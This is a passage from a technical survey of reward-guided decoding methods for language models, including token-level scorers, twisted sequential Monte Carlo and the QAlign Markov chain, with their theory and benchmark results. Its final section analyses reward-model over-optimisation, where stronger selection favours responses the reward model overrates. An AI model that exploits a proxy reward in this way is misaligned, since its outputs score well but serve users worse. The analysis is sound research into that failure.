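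The computational overhead depends on the relative size of the two models. Steering made decoding take 3.4 times as much compute for GPT-2 Large, but only 1.03 times as much for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The stored states also take up memory in proportion to k, which reduces the number of requests a server can handle at once.

### What training on complete pairs leaves open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that training on pairs of complete responses doesn't determine the scores of prefixes. They write the score of a response as a sum of token rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on these sums, and many different sets of token rewards have the same sum. In the extreme case, every token before the last has zero reward, and the last token's reward equals the whole score. Such a model ranks complete responses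 perfectly, but a token-by-token sampler that uses it behaves exactly like the reference policy until the final token.

The theorem allows arbitrary prefix scores but doesn't show that real networks produce them. A trained network may apply some of what it has learned about finished text to prefixes. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of human-written summaries, about ten at each of four lengths. Two people chose the more promising text in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 50% of those cut off at a quarter of their length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters. With so few pairs at each length, these figures are very rough.

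Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, made a related measurement on Anthropic's preference data. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and checked whether reward models still scored the preferred response higher. The models did so 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. Some errors are unavoidable, because the first five tokens rarely determine which response will be better. But when asked which prefix was better, the models agreed more than 65% of the time with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which stood in for human judges. So the models have some ability to judge the quality of unfinished text, as distinct from predicting how good the finished response will be.

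### A Bradley-Terry model for prefixes

Rashid and colleagues propose PARGS, which trains the reward model directly on prefixes. If response y⁺ beat y⁻ in the data, the first i tokens of y⁺ count as beating the first i tokens of y⁻. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied at many values of i. People didn't compare these prefixes, so the label means only that the preferred prefix came from the winning response.

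They argue that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores gives the log odds that a completion of one beats a completion of the other. But one score per prefix can't always express those odds. Suppose that completions of prefix A always get a reward of 0, completions of B always get 2, and completions of C get 10 or −10 with equal probability. A completion of C then beats one of A half the time and one of B almost exactly half the time, so all three prefixes would need nearly equal scores. But a completion of B beats one of A 88% of the time, so the scores of A and B would need to differ by 2.

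PARGS samples the next token in proportion to π_ref(z | s) exp(r(s, z)/β), where r is now the prefix score. Rashid and colleagues prove that this quantity is proportional to a ratio of probabilities from two reward-tilted distributions. The numerator is the probability of the extended prefix under a distribution that treats texts of i tokens as complete and tilts them by their scores. The denominator is the probability of the previous prefix under a separate distribution over texts of i − 1 tokens. An exact next-token probability is also a ratio, but both of its parts come from the same distribution over complete responses. Rashid and colleagues describe this mismatch as a tradeoff for making the sampler tractable.

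The proof uses only the sampling formula, so the same ratio also describes the sampling version of ARGS. The case for training on prefixes therefore has to come from the experiments, not the proof.

### One call for every next token

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PARGS, which the same group had proposed a year earlier, can score the opening of the best response below that of a worse response. In the paper's example, the best response beats a second response, which beats two bad ones that have the same opening as the best. That shared opening therefore wins one comparison against the second response's opening and loses two, so PARGS gives it a one-in-three chance of winning. An opening's score thus depends on how often the responses that begin with it in the data are bad.

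They make a similar objection to the expected value used in Controlled Decoding. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The expected values are 0 and 4, so the sampler prefers the second prefix, even though only the first can reach 6.

Their replacement, FaRMA, gives each prefix the score of its best possible completion:

V(s) = max V(s, z), over all next tokens z

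Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on complete pairs and a squared-error loss that pushes V(s) towards this maximum. If both losses reach their optimum, every prefix of the best response scores at least as high as any other prefix.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the aim. The soft value of the risky prefix is 5.3 at β = 1 and exceeds 4 whenever β is below about 3, so the reward-tilted distribution also favours that prefix under strong steering. At larger β, it favours the safe one. FaRMA's value is the limit of the soft value as β approaches zero, and it does not depend on how likely the generator is to reach the best ending. Rashid and colleagues argue that the value should not depend on the reference policy. This is correct if the aim is to find the highest-scoring response, but not if it is to optimise the KL-regularised objective. Taking the maximum over tens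 of thousands of estimated scores also tends to select an overestimate.

FaRMA's other change is to score every possible next token in one call. Scoring 20 candidates at each of 200 steps takes 4,000 calls with ARGS or PARGS, and 200 with FaRMA. In the tests, with k = 10, ARGS made about 597 scoring calls per summary and FaRMA made 53. Generating 100 summaries took 32 minutes with ARGS, 5 with FaRMA and 2 without steering.

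### What prefix training gained

The table gives average rewards from the two papers. The rows use different generators and reward models, so scores are comparable only within a row. The 2024 experiments used GPT-2 Large for summaries of Reddit posts and Zephyr-7B for UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The 2025 experiments used Llama 3.2 1B for the summaries and Pythia-2.8B for Anthropic's dialogue data.

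| Test | Unsteered | Controlled Decoding | ARGS | PARGS | FaRMA | DPO | PPO | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2024 | −0.11 | 0.32 | 1.57 | 2.36 | – | 0.81 | 2.41 | 2.20 |
| UltraFeedback, 2024 | −0.18 | −0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 | – | −0.57 | – | 1.15 |
| Summaries, 2025 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 2.05 | 2.08 | 2.05 | – |
| Dialogue, 2025 | 1.18 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.63 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 1.92 | – |

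In 2024, training on prefixes clearly helped with summaries, and GPT-4 preferred PARGS's summaries to ARGS's 73% of the time. In 2025, with a newer generator, the two methods' scores differed by 0.10, less than the standard error of either. FaRMA's lead over ARGS on summaries is much larger than the standard error, but its lead over PARGS in dialogue is not much larger. Each average covers only 50 to 100 prompts.

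These methods compare least favorably with best-of-10, which scored far above PARGS on UltraFeedback. In a separate 2024 dialogue test with Llama-2-7B, best-of-10 scored 0.17 against −0.88 for PARGS, and GPT-4 rated it better 53% of the time and PARGS better 36%. The 2025 paper left out best-of-n and cited an earlier finding that CARDS, a method that scores whole segments of text and redraws weak ones, earns more reward with less computation. CARDS scored 1.73 on summaries, below FaRMA, and 1.92 in dialogue, slightly above FaRMA, but it took three to four times as long.

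Other baselines were weak. Controlled Decoding ran token by token instead of in blocks, although Mudgal and colleagues had already found that the token-by-token form did little for human preferences. DPO scored below the unsteered generator on UltraFeedback, which suggests poor training settings more than a fault in the method.

The 2024 estimates of computation are also too favourable to PARGS. Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS with k = 10 adds 0.47 times the computation of Llama-2-7B, while best-of-10 adds 9 times. For PARGS, they count only one new token per candidate, as if the scorer could store its earlier states. But their scorer there was DeBERTa, a bidirectional model, which has to process the whole text again for each candidate.

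### A reward made of token probabilities

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, get a reward for every token by giving the reward model the form of a language model. This second model, the guide, assigns a probability π_r to each next token, and the reward of a response is the sum of the logarithms:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Training uses ordinary preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, with these sums (times a constant) as the two scores. During generation, the sampler combines the two models' probabilities:

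π(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) × π_r(z | s)^(1/β)

Each token takes one pass through the generator and one through the guide, however many candidates there are.

Restricting rewards to log-probabilities loses no generality for complete responses. Exponentiating any reward and dividing by the sum over all responses to the prompt gives a probability distribution whose logarithm differs from the original reward only by a constant for that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues showed that such a constant changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. The log-probability form also removes the ambiguity in prefix scores. The guide's token probabilities must add to one at every step, so the rewards of all complete responses determine the reward of each token.

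But they don't determine it the way exact sampling requires. In the previous section's two-token example, token a always leads to a reward of 1, while token b leads to 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise to 0. A guide that represents these rewards exactly gives probability 0.11 to the response starting with a, 0.84 to the b response with reward 3, and 0.04 to the b response with reward 0. At β = 1, the combined rule then picks token a with probability 0.11, while the reward-tilted distribution picks it with probability 0.36. The guide gives every ending of b equal weight when it sums exp(r), whereas the soft value weights each ending by how likely the generator is to write it. The sampler ends up 1.16 nats from the reference policy instead of the intended 0.63.

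A guide whose token probabilities are proportional to exp(V(s, z)), where V is the soft value, would make the rule exact. So Xu and colleagues are right that the form can steer a generator towards any distribution that an ordinary reward model can define. But their training objective fits the rewards of complete responses and has no term that leads to this guide. The guide also starts from a pretrained model and trains on a limited set of pairs, which may introduce other errors.

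Xu and colleagues report that in their experiments GenARM beat earlier methods for steering a frozen generator and matched DPO, and that a 7-billion-parameter guide can steer a 70-billion-parameter generator. The guide adds roughly a tenth to the computation per token, while best-of-n needs several complete responses from the large model. The large model needs no training, but the guide must share its vocabulary for the multiplication to work directly.

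An operator can also train separate guides for, say, helpfulness and harmlessness, and change their exponents for each user. *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate guides with a single guide whose parameters depend on the chosen weights, and *UniARM* (2026) develops a unified guide for the same purpose. Other methods train no guide and instead compute the reward from the difference between two existing models.

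### Step scorers learned from outcome scorers

An outcome reward model scores complete responses, while a process reward model scores intermediate steps. Human labels for steps are expensive, so Xie and colleagues train a process model, SP-PRM, from preference pairs and an existing outcome model.

They start from a condition called score consistency. If one response scores higher than another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a scorer with this property can guide a search to the highest-scoring response. But a scorer that strictly meets this condition can barely distinguish between prefixes. In the two-token example, b with its good ending scores higher than a, so b must score at least as high as a. But a scores higher than b with its bad ending, so a must also score at least as high as b. The two tokens must therefore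 have the same score, which gives the search no basis for choosing between them.

In practice, Xie and colleagues only push the scorer towards consistency. They cut the responses in each pair at random points and train on the shortened pairs, much as PARGS does. They then filter the pairs with the outcome model, discarding any pair in which it scores the prefix from the losing response higher. They weight the remaining pairs by the model's confidence, so that a pair with a 90% preference counts about twice as much as one with 60%. The filter relies on the outcome model's scores for unfinished text, which the method is meant to replace. The justification for the filter is the agreement of more than 65% with the stand-in judges.

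The table shows how often GPT-4 rated the steered response at least as good as the unsteered one on Anthropic's data, for generators from Meta's Llama 3 family.

| Method | 3B, outcome model | 3B, SP-PRM | 8B, outcome model | 8B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 56.3% | 57.0% | 52.7% | 55.3% |
| Beam search over chunks | 68.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| CARDS | 62.3% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 67.3% |
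| Best-of-16 | 69.0% | 67.0% | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 71.7% | 77.7% | 70.3% | 75.0% |

The new scorer helped in nine of the ten comparisons, but better scoring of prefixes can't fully explain the gains. Best-of-64 scores only complete responses, and it gained about as much as the beam search. ARGS, which depends most on prefix scores, gained less than either, at 0.7 and 2.6 points. The extra training may have produced a scorer that agrees better with GPT-4. Scoring larger pieces of text also made more difference than changing the scorer. With the original outcome model, the beam search was already 12 to 13 points ahead of ARGS.

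### Guiding models that describe images

A vision-language model takes an image along with the prompt, and it often describes objects that aren't in the image. Such errors can begin with a single word, which is the reason to steer the model token by token. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts GenARM's guide to this problem.

The training pairs need no human labels. The generator first answers a question about the original image, and this answer becomes the rejected response. It then answers the same question about several altered copies of the image and merges those answers into the preferred response. In one example, the merged answer included a red traffic light and a billboard that the first answer had missed.

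The guide is TinyLLaVA, which has 1.5 billion parameters. If its vocabulary differs from the generator's, the sampler converts the guide's most likely tokens to text and retokenises that text with the generator's tokeniser. It then combines the probabilities as GenARM does, but always takes the most likely token.

Chen and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gained 8.6% on MMVet, a test of general ability, and 6.7% on POPE, a test for invented objects. They report comparable gains for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the 27.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-VL2. Training the guide took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for the methods that retrain the generator. Critic-V, in which a second model criticises the generator's reasoning, was the only other method in the comparison that leaves the generator frozen, so the results don't show whether the guide does better than best-of-n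 with an ordinary reward model. The preferred responses combine several answers and tend to contain more detail, but they are constructed without checking that the added details are correct. The evidence for fewer invented objects therefore comes from the benchmark scores.

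## Particle and Markov chain sampling

A token-by-token sampler uses each prefix score once and never revises earlier tokens, so an error in the score stays in the output. Two older families of statistical methods use the reward of finished responses to correct such errors. Sequential Monte Carlo grows several responses in parallel, copying the promising ones and dropping the others. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one complete response and repeatedly rewrites parts of it. With enough computation, both can sample from the reward-tilted distribution even if every prefix score is inaccurate.

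### Sequential Monte Carlo

The sampler keeps K unfinished responses, known as particles. It also needs a twist function ψ, which estimates the average of exp(r/β) over the generator's completions of a prefix. The exact twist is exp(V/β), where V is the soft value. Sampling works as follows:

1. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the reference policy.
2. Give each particle the weight ψ(new prefix) / ψ(old prefix), with ψ = 1 for the empty prefix.
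3. Draw K particles from the current K, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. This is the resampling step. A particle with a high weight may be copied several times, and one with a low weight may vanish.
4. Repeat until the responses are complete. For the last token, use the weight exp(r/β) / ψ(old prefix), which contains the real reward.
5. Return one finished response, drawn in proportion to these final weights.

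The weights along any one path multiply to

ψ(s₁) × ψ(s₂)/ψ(s₁) × … × exp(r/β)/ψ(s_T₋₁) = exp(r/β)

The twists determine which prefixes get more computation, but they cancel in the total weight of a response, which depends only on its reward. As K grows, the distribution of the returned response therefore approaches the reward-tilted distribution for any positive twists.

Without the intermediate resampling, the procedure is soft best-of-n with n = K. Blockwise best-of-K keeps only one prefix after each block and never applies a final correction.

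### Exact and inexact twists

In the two-token example, token a always leads to a reward of 1, while b leads to 3 one time in five and otherwise to 0. At β = 1, the exact twists are 2.72 for a and 4.82 for b. A sampler that uses expected values instead has twists of exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(0.6) = 1.82, so it undervalues b. The table gives the shares of a very large number of particles after resampling on the first token and drawing the ending.

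| Response | Target | Share, exact twists | Final weight | Share, expected-value twists | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, reward 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| b, reward 3 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 4.17 | 0.08 | 11.0 |
| b, reward 0 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Multiplying each share by its weight and renormalising gives the target in both cases. But with expected-value twists, the 8% of particles that reached the good ending have more than half of the total weight, so a small set of particles may easily give a poor approximation of the target.

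A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size, 1 / Σ W², where the W are the weights divided by their sum. Four equal weights give 4, and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.9. For 100 particles in the example, the final weights have an effective sample size of about 38 with exact twists, 32 with no twists and 26 with expected-value twists, so bad twists can give a lower effective sample size than using none.

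The final weights vary even with exact twists because the unsteered generator draws the last token. The sampler can also use the twists to draw tokens, choosing each next token in proportion to π_ref × ψ and adjusting the weights to account for the new drawing probabilities. If the twists are exact up to and including the last token, every particle has the same total weight, Z = 3.77, so one particle is enough. The procedure is then the same as the exact next-token rule. With inexact twists, the sampler approximates that rule and adds a correction through the weights.

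### Learning the twists

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) presents contrastive twist learning, a method for training the twist function. Training raises log ψ on prefixes of responses drawn from the target and lowers it on prefixes that follow the distribution implied by the current twists. The two effects cancel once the distributions match.

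Training the twists requires samples from the target, which the sampler itself is supposed to produce. Rejection sampling gives exact samples if good responses aren't too rare. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues run the sampler with its current twists and weight the finished responses by their real rewards. These samples can be poor early in training.

The training loss is KL(target‖twisted distribution), summed over prefix lengths. This direction of the divergence penalises missing any part of the target, which suits a particle method because a prefix can't be recovered once all its copies are gone.

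### Measuring the distance from the target

Checking how close samples are to the target normally requires the normalizing constant Z, so few papers do it. Zhao and colleagues instead bound log Z from both sides. The product of the average weights at each step is an unbiased estimate of Z. The expected logarithm of this estimate is at most log Z, so averaging the logarithm over repeated runs gives a lower bound. For the upper bound, they include one exact sample from the target among the particles and guarantee it at least one copy at every resampling.

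The gap between the upper and lower bounds on log Z is at least the sum of KL(sampler‖target) and KL(target‖sampler). In the two-token example with one particle and no twists, the sampler is the reference policy. The lower bound is the reference policy's average reward, 0.80, and the upper bound is the target's, 1.96, while the true log Z is 1.33. The gap of 1.16 nats equals the sum of the two divergences, 0.53 and 0.63. With more particles, the gap can be larger than this sum.

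The need for an exact target sample limits the method. For rare behaviour under strong steering, such a sample may be unavailable, leaving only the lower bound.

The 2024 experiments used small models. In the hardest sampling test, a 33-million-parameter story generator had to produce text that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, a task useful for finding rare failures. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and weighting whole responses usually found no qualifying text. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned twists eventually came close to the target when the generator drew the tokens. Using the twists to draw the tokens achieved this with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling then made no difference, so the improvement came from the twists.

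Zhao and colleagues then compared ways of training the twists, using single samples without resampling. Each cell gives KL(sampler‖target) followed by KL(target‖sampler), in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
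| FUDGE twists | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| DPG (changes the weights) | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO (changes the weights) | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

Soft Q-learning fits each twist to the average twist one token later. SIXO trains a classifier to distinguish prefixes drawn from the target from those drawn from the generator. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a policy to minimise KL(target‖policy), while PPO minimises KL(policy‖target). In the first two tasks, steering a frozen generator came about as close to the target as retraining it. The infilling task required 15 tokens that would make a given ten-token continuation likely, and DPG was clearly better on it. Even the best twists were about 20 nats from the target in one direction of the KL divergence, so learned twists can be very far from exact when the requirement is specific.

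### How accurate the twists must be

Unbiasedness does not determine how many particles are enough. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) identifies the Bellman error as the quantity that governs how much computation is needed. An exact twist equals the average, over the generator's choices, of the twists one step later. The Bellman error ε is the smallest number for which a twist and this average are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. For the expected-value twists above, the twist at b is 1.82 but the average after its next token is 4.82, a ratio of 2.64, so ε is at least 1.64.

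Suppose a response has T steps, which may be tokens or whole sentences, and the twist changes by a factor of at most L per step. Zhu and Lu prove that if nothing more is known about the twists, any sampler that only draws continuations and looks up twists needs time of order L^(2T/3) in the worst case. If the Bellman error is at most ε, the corresponding lower bound is (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For 100 steps, this factor is 575 at ε = 0.1 but only 1.9 at ε = 0.01. The error per step has to shrink roughly as 1/T to keep the time from growing exponentially with T.

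They also give a number of particles that is always enough when the generator draws the tokens:

N = L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

Here δ is the allowed total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the sampler and the target give to any set of responses. When ε is about 1/T, the factor with the exponent stays below e⁶ ≈ 400, so the computation required grows only polynomially with length.

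Whether particle sampling needs fewer samples than rejection sampling of whole responses depends on the response length. With L = 2, δ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the formula gives about 12 million particles, while rejection sampling can need around 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ responses. With 20 steps and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 1.7 million particles, and rejection sampling needs around a million responses. Using many particles is therefore clearly better only when responses are long and the twists are accurate at every step. However, the formula gives a number of particles that is guaranteed to be enough, and real tasks may need far fewer.

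Zhu and Lu also show that guiding a single response token by token with inexact twists leaves a total variation error of up to 2Tε that more computation cannot remove. Sequential Monte Carlo, which adds resampling, can make the error as small as desired with enough particles. But their results are purely theoretical and assume that the Bellman error is small at every possible prefix, including ones the generator almost never produces, an assumption nobody can verify for a neural network.

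A small Bellman error means only that the prefix scores agree with the reward model's final scores. The twists can be exact even when the reward model scores wrong answers above correct ones.

In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the same trade-off between accuracy and the number of prefix evaluations. They find conditions under which a finite number of particles is enough, and they prove a limit that applies to all particle filtering methods, the family that includes sequential Monte Carlo.

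### When the particles become copies

Resampling reduces the number of distinct responses. Even if all the weights are equal, one round keeps only about 63% of a large set of particles and fills the remaining places with copies. If a sampler resamples 16 particles at every token, they will typically all descend from a single prefix after about 30 rounds. In a 300-token response, the 16 particles would then share roughly their first 270 tokens, so the sampler could no longer use the reward to select among different openings.

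*Sampling for Quality* (2026) uses two standard remedies. The sampler resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, and otherwise carries the weights forward. It then makes the copies diverge again with Metropolis-Hastings moves, which propose a change to a prefix and accept or reject it in a way that preserves the intended distribution. These proposals require extra computation.

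Twists are hardest to learn when the reward arrives only at the end. If the twists are the same for every prefix, the intermediate weights carry no information and resampling only reduces variety. Misleading twists are more harmful. In the earlier bleach-and-vinegar example, the reward model scored "mix" 2 points below "ask", although "mix" usually leads to the safety warning. If a sampler with four particles uses exp(r) as the twist, no copies of "mix" remain after one resampling in 56% of runs. The final correction would give any surviving "mix" responses a large extra weight, but it can't restore lost prefixes.

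### QAlign

Markov chain methods avoid prefix scores by always working with complete responses. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, introduce QAlign, which starts with one response from the generator and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a position in the current response y uniformly at random.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the generator write a new ending, which gives a proposed response y′.
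3. Move to y′ with probability min{1, exp((r(y′) − r(y))/β) × |y|/|y′|}, where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Otherwise, stay at y.

The acceptance rule comes from the 1970 Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which compares the target probabilities of y′ and y, then corrects for how likely the proposal step is to move in each direction. The target ratio contains the generator's probabilities of the two endings. Because the generator samples the proposed ending, the correction contains the same probabilities inverted, so they cancel, as does Z. This leaves the reward difference and a ratio of lengths, which arises because any given position is less likely to be picked in a longer response.

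Suppose β is 0.5 and the current response has 100 tokens. If the proposal scores 0.6 lower and has 120 tokens, the chain accepts it with probability exp(−1.2) × 100/120 ≈ 0.25. If a 120-token proposal scores 0.6 higher, the chain always accepts it.

The two-token example shows why this rule preserves the target distribution. From a, the chain reaches the good ending of b by picking the first position (probability 0.5), drawing that response (0.1) and always accepting it. To return, it picks the first position (0.5), draws a (0.5) and accepts with probability exp(−2) = 0.14. When responses follow the target distribution, the first move happens in 0.36 × 0.05 = 1.8% of steps and the second in 0.53 × 0.034 = 1.8%. The two rates are equal for every such pair of moves, so a chain that has reached the target distribution stays there.

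QAlign needs neither logits nor a trained value model. An operator can use it with a closed model if the interface allows the model to continue a given prefix. Faria and Smith tested it only on open-weight models.

### How quickly the chain moves

The chain converges to the target from any starting response, but the convergence theorem doesn't specify how many steps this takes. Successive responses share all tokens before the chosen position. In a 300-token solution, only one proposal in ten changes anything in the first 30 tokens, where the approach may already have been set. Faria and Smith acknowledge that this limits how quickly the chain explores.

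Strong steering slows the chain further. In the two-token example, once the chain reaches the good ending, it stays there for about 16 steps on average at β = 1 and about 165 at β = 0.5. A chain that reaches one high-scoring response can therefore stay there for the rest of its run and miss others.

Faria and Smith chose β to get an acceptance rate of about 50% on 128 training problems, so that the chain would keep moving. But a good β also depends on how far the reward model can be trusted. A 50% acceptance rate also does not show that the chain explores well, because many of the accepted moves may only reword the last few sentences.

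Better proposals can help. Zhu and Lu analyse a chain that proposes complete responses written with twist guidance. Under their small-error assumption, the number of chain steps needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed error. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% roughly doubles the number of steps, whereas their formula for sequential Monte Carlo needs ten times as many particles. However, each proposal takes a lot of computation because each of its T steps samples on the order of T² candidates. QAlign, which writes its endings without guidance, has no comparable guarantee.

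### QAlign's results

The method chooses its output by comparing the responses in the chain, rather than returning the last one. For questions with a definite answer, it returns the most common answer. For open-ended instructions, it returns the response whose wording overlaps most, on average, with the others.

The main test used the version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from before its preference training. Every method drew 1,024 responses per prompt. Weighted voting, which has the same limit as QAlign, samples independent responses and weights each vote by exp(r/β). The last row uses the DPO-trained version of the model with unweighted votes. Figures are percentages.

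| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | MMLU-Redux | TruthfulQA | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 74.3 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 45.3 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Voting | 86.3 | 49.4 | 59.4 | 43.7 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| Weighted voting | 85.2 | 53.0 | 62.2 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| QAlign | 87.8 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 51.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO model, voting | 87.9 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 45.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

QAlign differs from best-of-n in both its sampler and its use of voting, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sampler. Plain voting, which doesn't use the reward model, already beats best-of-n by almost nine points.

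Weighted voting is the fairer comparison because it targets the same distribution as QAlign. QAlign leads by 7.9 points on average, but about two thirds of that comes from IFEval, a test of following detailed instructions. The two are nearly equal on MMLU-Redux, a set of knowledge questions. The five-point lead on MATH500 is better evidence that the chain helps, since it can keep the start of a good solution and try new endings, while weighted voting can only reweight independent samples from the generator.

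In the table, QAlign clearly beats DPO on MATH500 and TruthfulQA and narrowly loses on three other benchmarks, though Faria and Smith say it consistently outperforms DPO. Without TruthfulQA, QAlign averages 70.9 and DPO averages 70.7.

A second test used Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model trained specifically for school arithmetic, and drew up to 4,096 solutions per problem. On GSM8K, QAlign's error rate kept falling as the budget grew. Best-of-n did better than QAlign at smaller budgets, but got worse as the budget grew further. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in the problems and adds irrelevant clauses, QAlign matched plain voting only at a large budget and did not beat it. The reward model was less reliable on these altered problems.

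A QAlign step rewrites about half of a response on average, so it generates fewer tokens than sampling a new response. But the steps must run one after another, while best-of-n can draw all its candidates at once. An operator can run several chains in parallel, but each chain needs time to move away from its starting response.

### Other recent samplers

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search over the generator's internal activations instead of its tokens. At each position, the method adds Gaussian noise to the pre-logit, the vector that the last layer turns into logits, and then takes the most likely token. After scoring n such responses, it averages their noise vectors, giving more weight to those that led to high rewards, and centres the next round's noise on this average.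 The weights also correct for the shift in the centre.

The method returns the highest-scoring response from all rounds, so it is closer to a guided best-of-n than to a sampler for the reward-tilted distribution. Its reference is also different, because without noise the method reduces to greedy decoding. Kanai and colleagues report that the reward rises faster with the number of samples than under best-of-n. The method therefore searches more efficiently for responses that the reward model scores highly, which is an improvement only if those responses are good.

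**Learned acceptance thresholds.** Rejection sampling can also work one step at a time, by accepting a proposed step with probability exp(V/β − B), where the bound B replaces r_max/β. Using the same bound for every state wastes many proposals. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a network to set B for each state so that V/β exceeds B with probability at most δ.

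For the first token of the two-token example at β = 1, the general bound B = 3 requires 5.3 proposals on average. Lowering B to 1.57, the soft value of b, reduces this to 1.3, and sampling is still exact. Lowering it further to 1 accepts every proposal, which removes the steering. The user controls this trade-off between the number of proposals and accuracy through δ, and the paper bounds the resulting total variation error.

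Madhow and colleagues tested the method on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The state is a partly masked text rather than a prefix, but the same soft-value formula applies. With one fixed prompt, the method matched best-of-n with 20–40% fewer calls to the generator. The saving was much larger on a two-dimensional toy problem, where the method needed one-seventh as many calls as best-of-n.

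**Twists for diffusion models.** *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to learn twists when the sampler is still far from the target. A handful of high-reward samples then dominate the weights, which makes training unstable. Each round therefore aims for the distribution closest to the final target among those within a fixed KL divergence of the current sampler. To do this, the method raises the importance weights to a power below one. At a power of 0.5, for example, a sample with 100 times the weight of another counts only 10 times as much. The method then fits the twists to the reweighted samples and uses them to start the next round.

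Wang and colleagues report that their method achieves higher rewards than other methods for frozen generators, on both text and images, at the same inference budget. That budget does not include training the twists, and the higher rewards came with a trade-off between quality and diversity.

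## What happens when the reward model is wrong

A more accurate sampler returns more of the responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates. The reward model's average error understates the effect of these mistakes, because selecting for high scores also selects for large overestimates. As steering gets stronger, the true reward may rise more slowly than the score, level off or fall.

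### The winner's curse

Khalaf and colleagues apply the term "winner's curse" to best-of-n. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose four responses are equally good, each with a true reward of 1. The reward model scores each one either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability, so its average error is zero. The highest score is 2 unless all four errors are negative, which happens one time in sixteen. The highest-scoring response therefore has an average score of 1.875, although its true reward is 1.

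Responses usually differ in quality, so selecting on the score favours both quality and error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, where the score is the true reward plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, a response with score s has an average true reward of

s × Var(true reward) / ( Var(true reward) + Var(error) )

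With both variances equal to 1, half of the score is error on average. The sample that best-of-4 selects has an average score of 1.46 and an average true reward of 0.73. For best-of-1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. The overestimate grows with n, but so does the true reward, so the winner's curse alone doesn't make stronger selection harmful.

The true reward falls when bad responses are concentrated at the top of the score range. Suppose 79% of the generator's responses are ordinary, with a true reward of 1, and 20% are excellent, with a true reward of 2. The reward model scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1% are worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model scores them 3.

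| n | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| 11 | 2.03 | 1.72 |
| 50 | 2.39 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 2.99 | 0.01 |

At first, extra draws mostly add excellent responses. Beyond n = 11, they mostly add worthless ones, and from n = 52 best-of-n does worse than a single draw. Gao and colleagues suggest length as a realistic source of such errors. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

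### Over-optimisation curves

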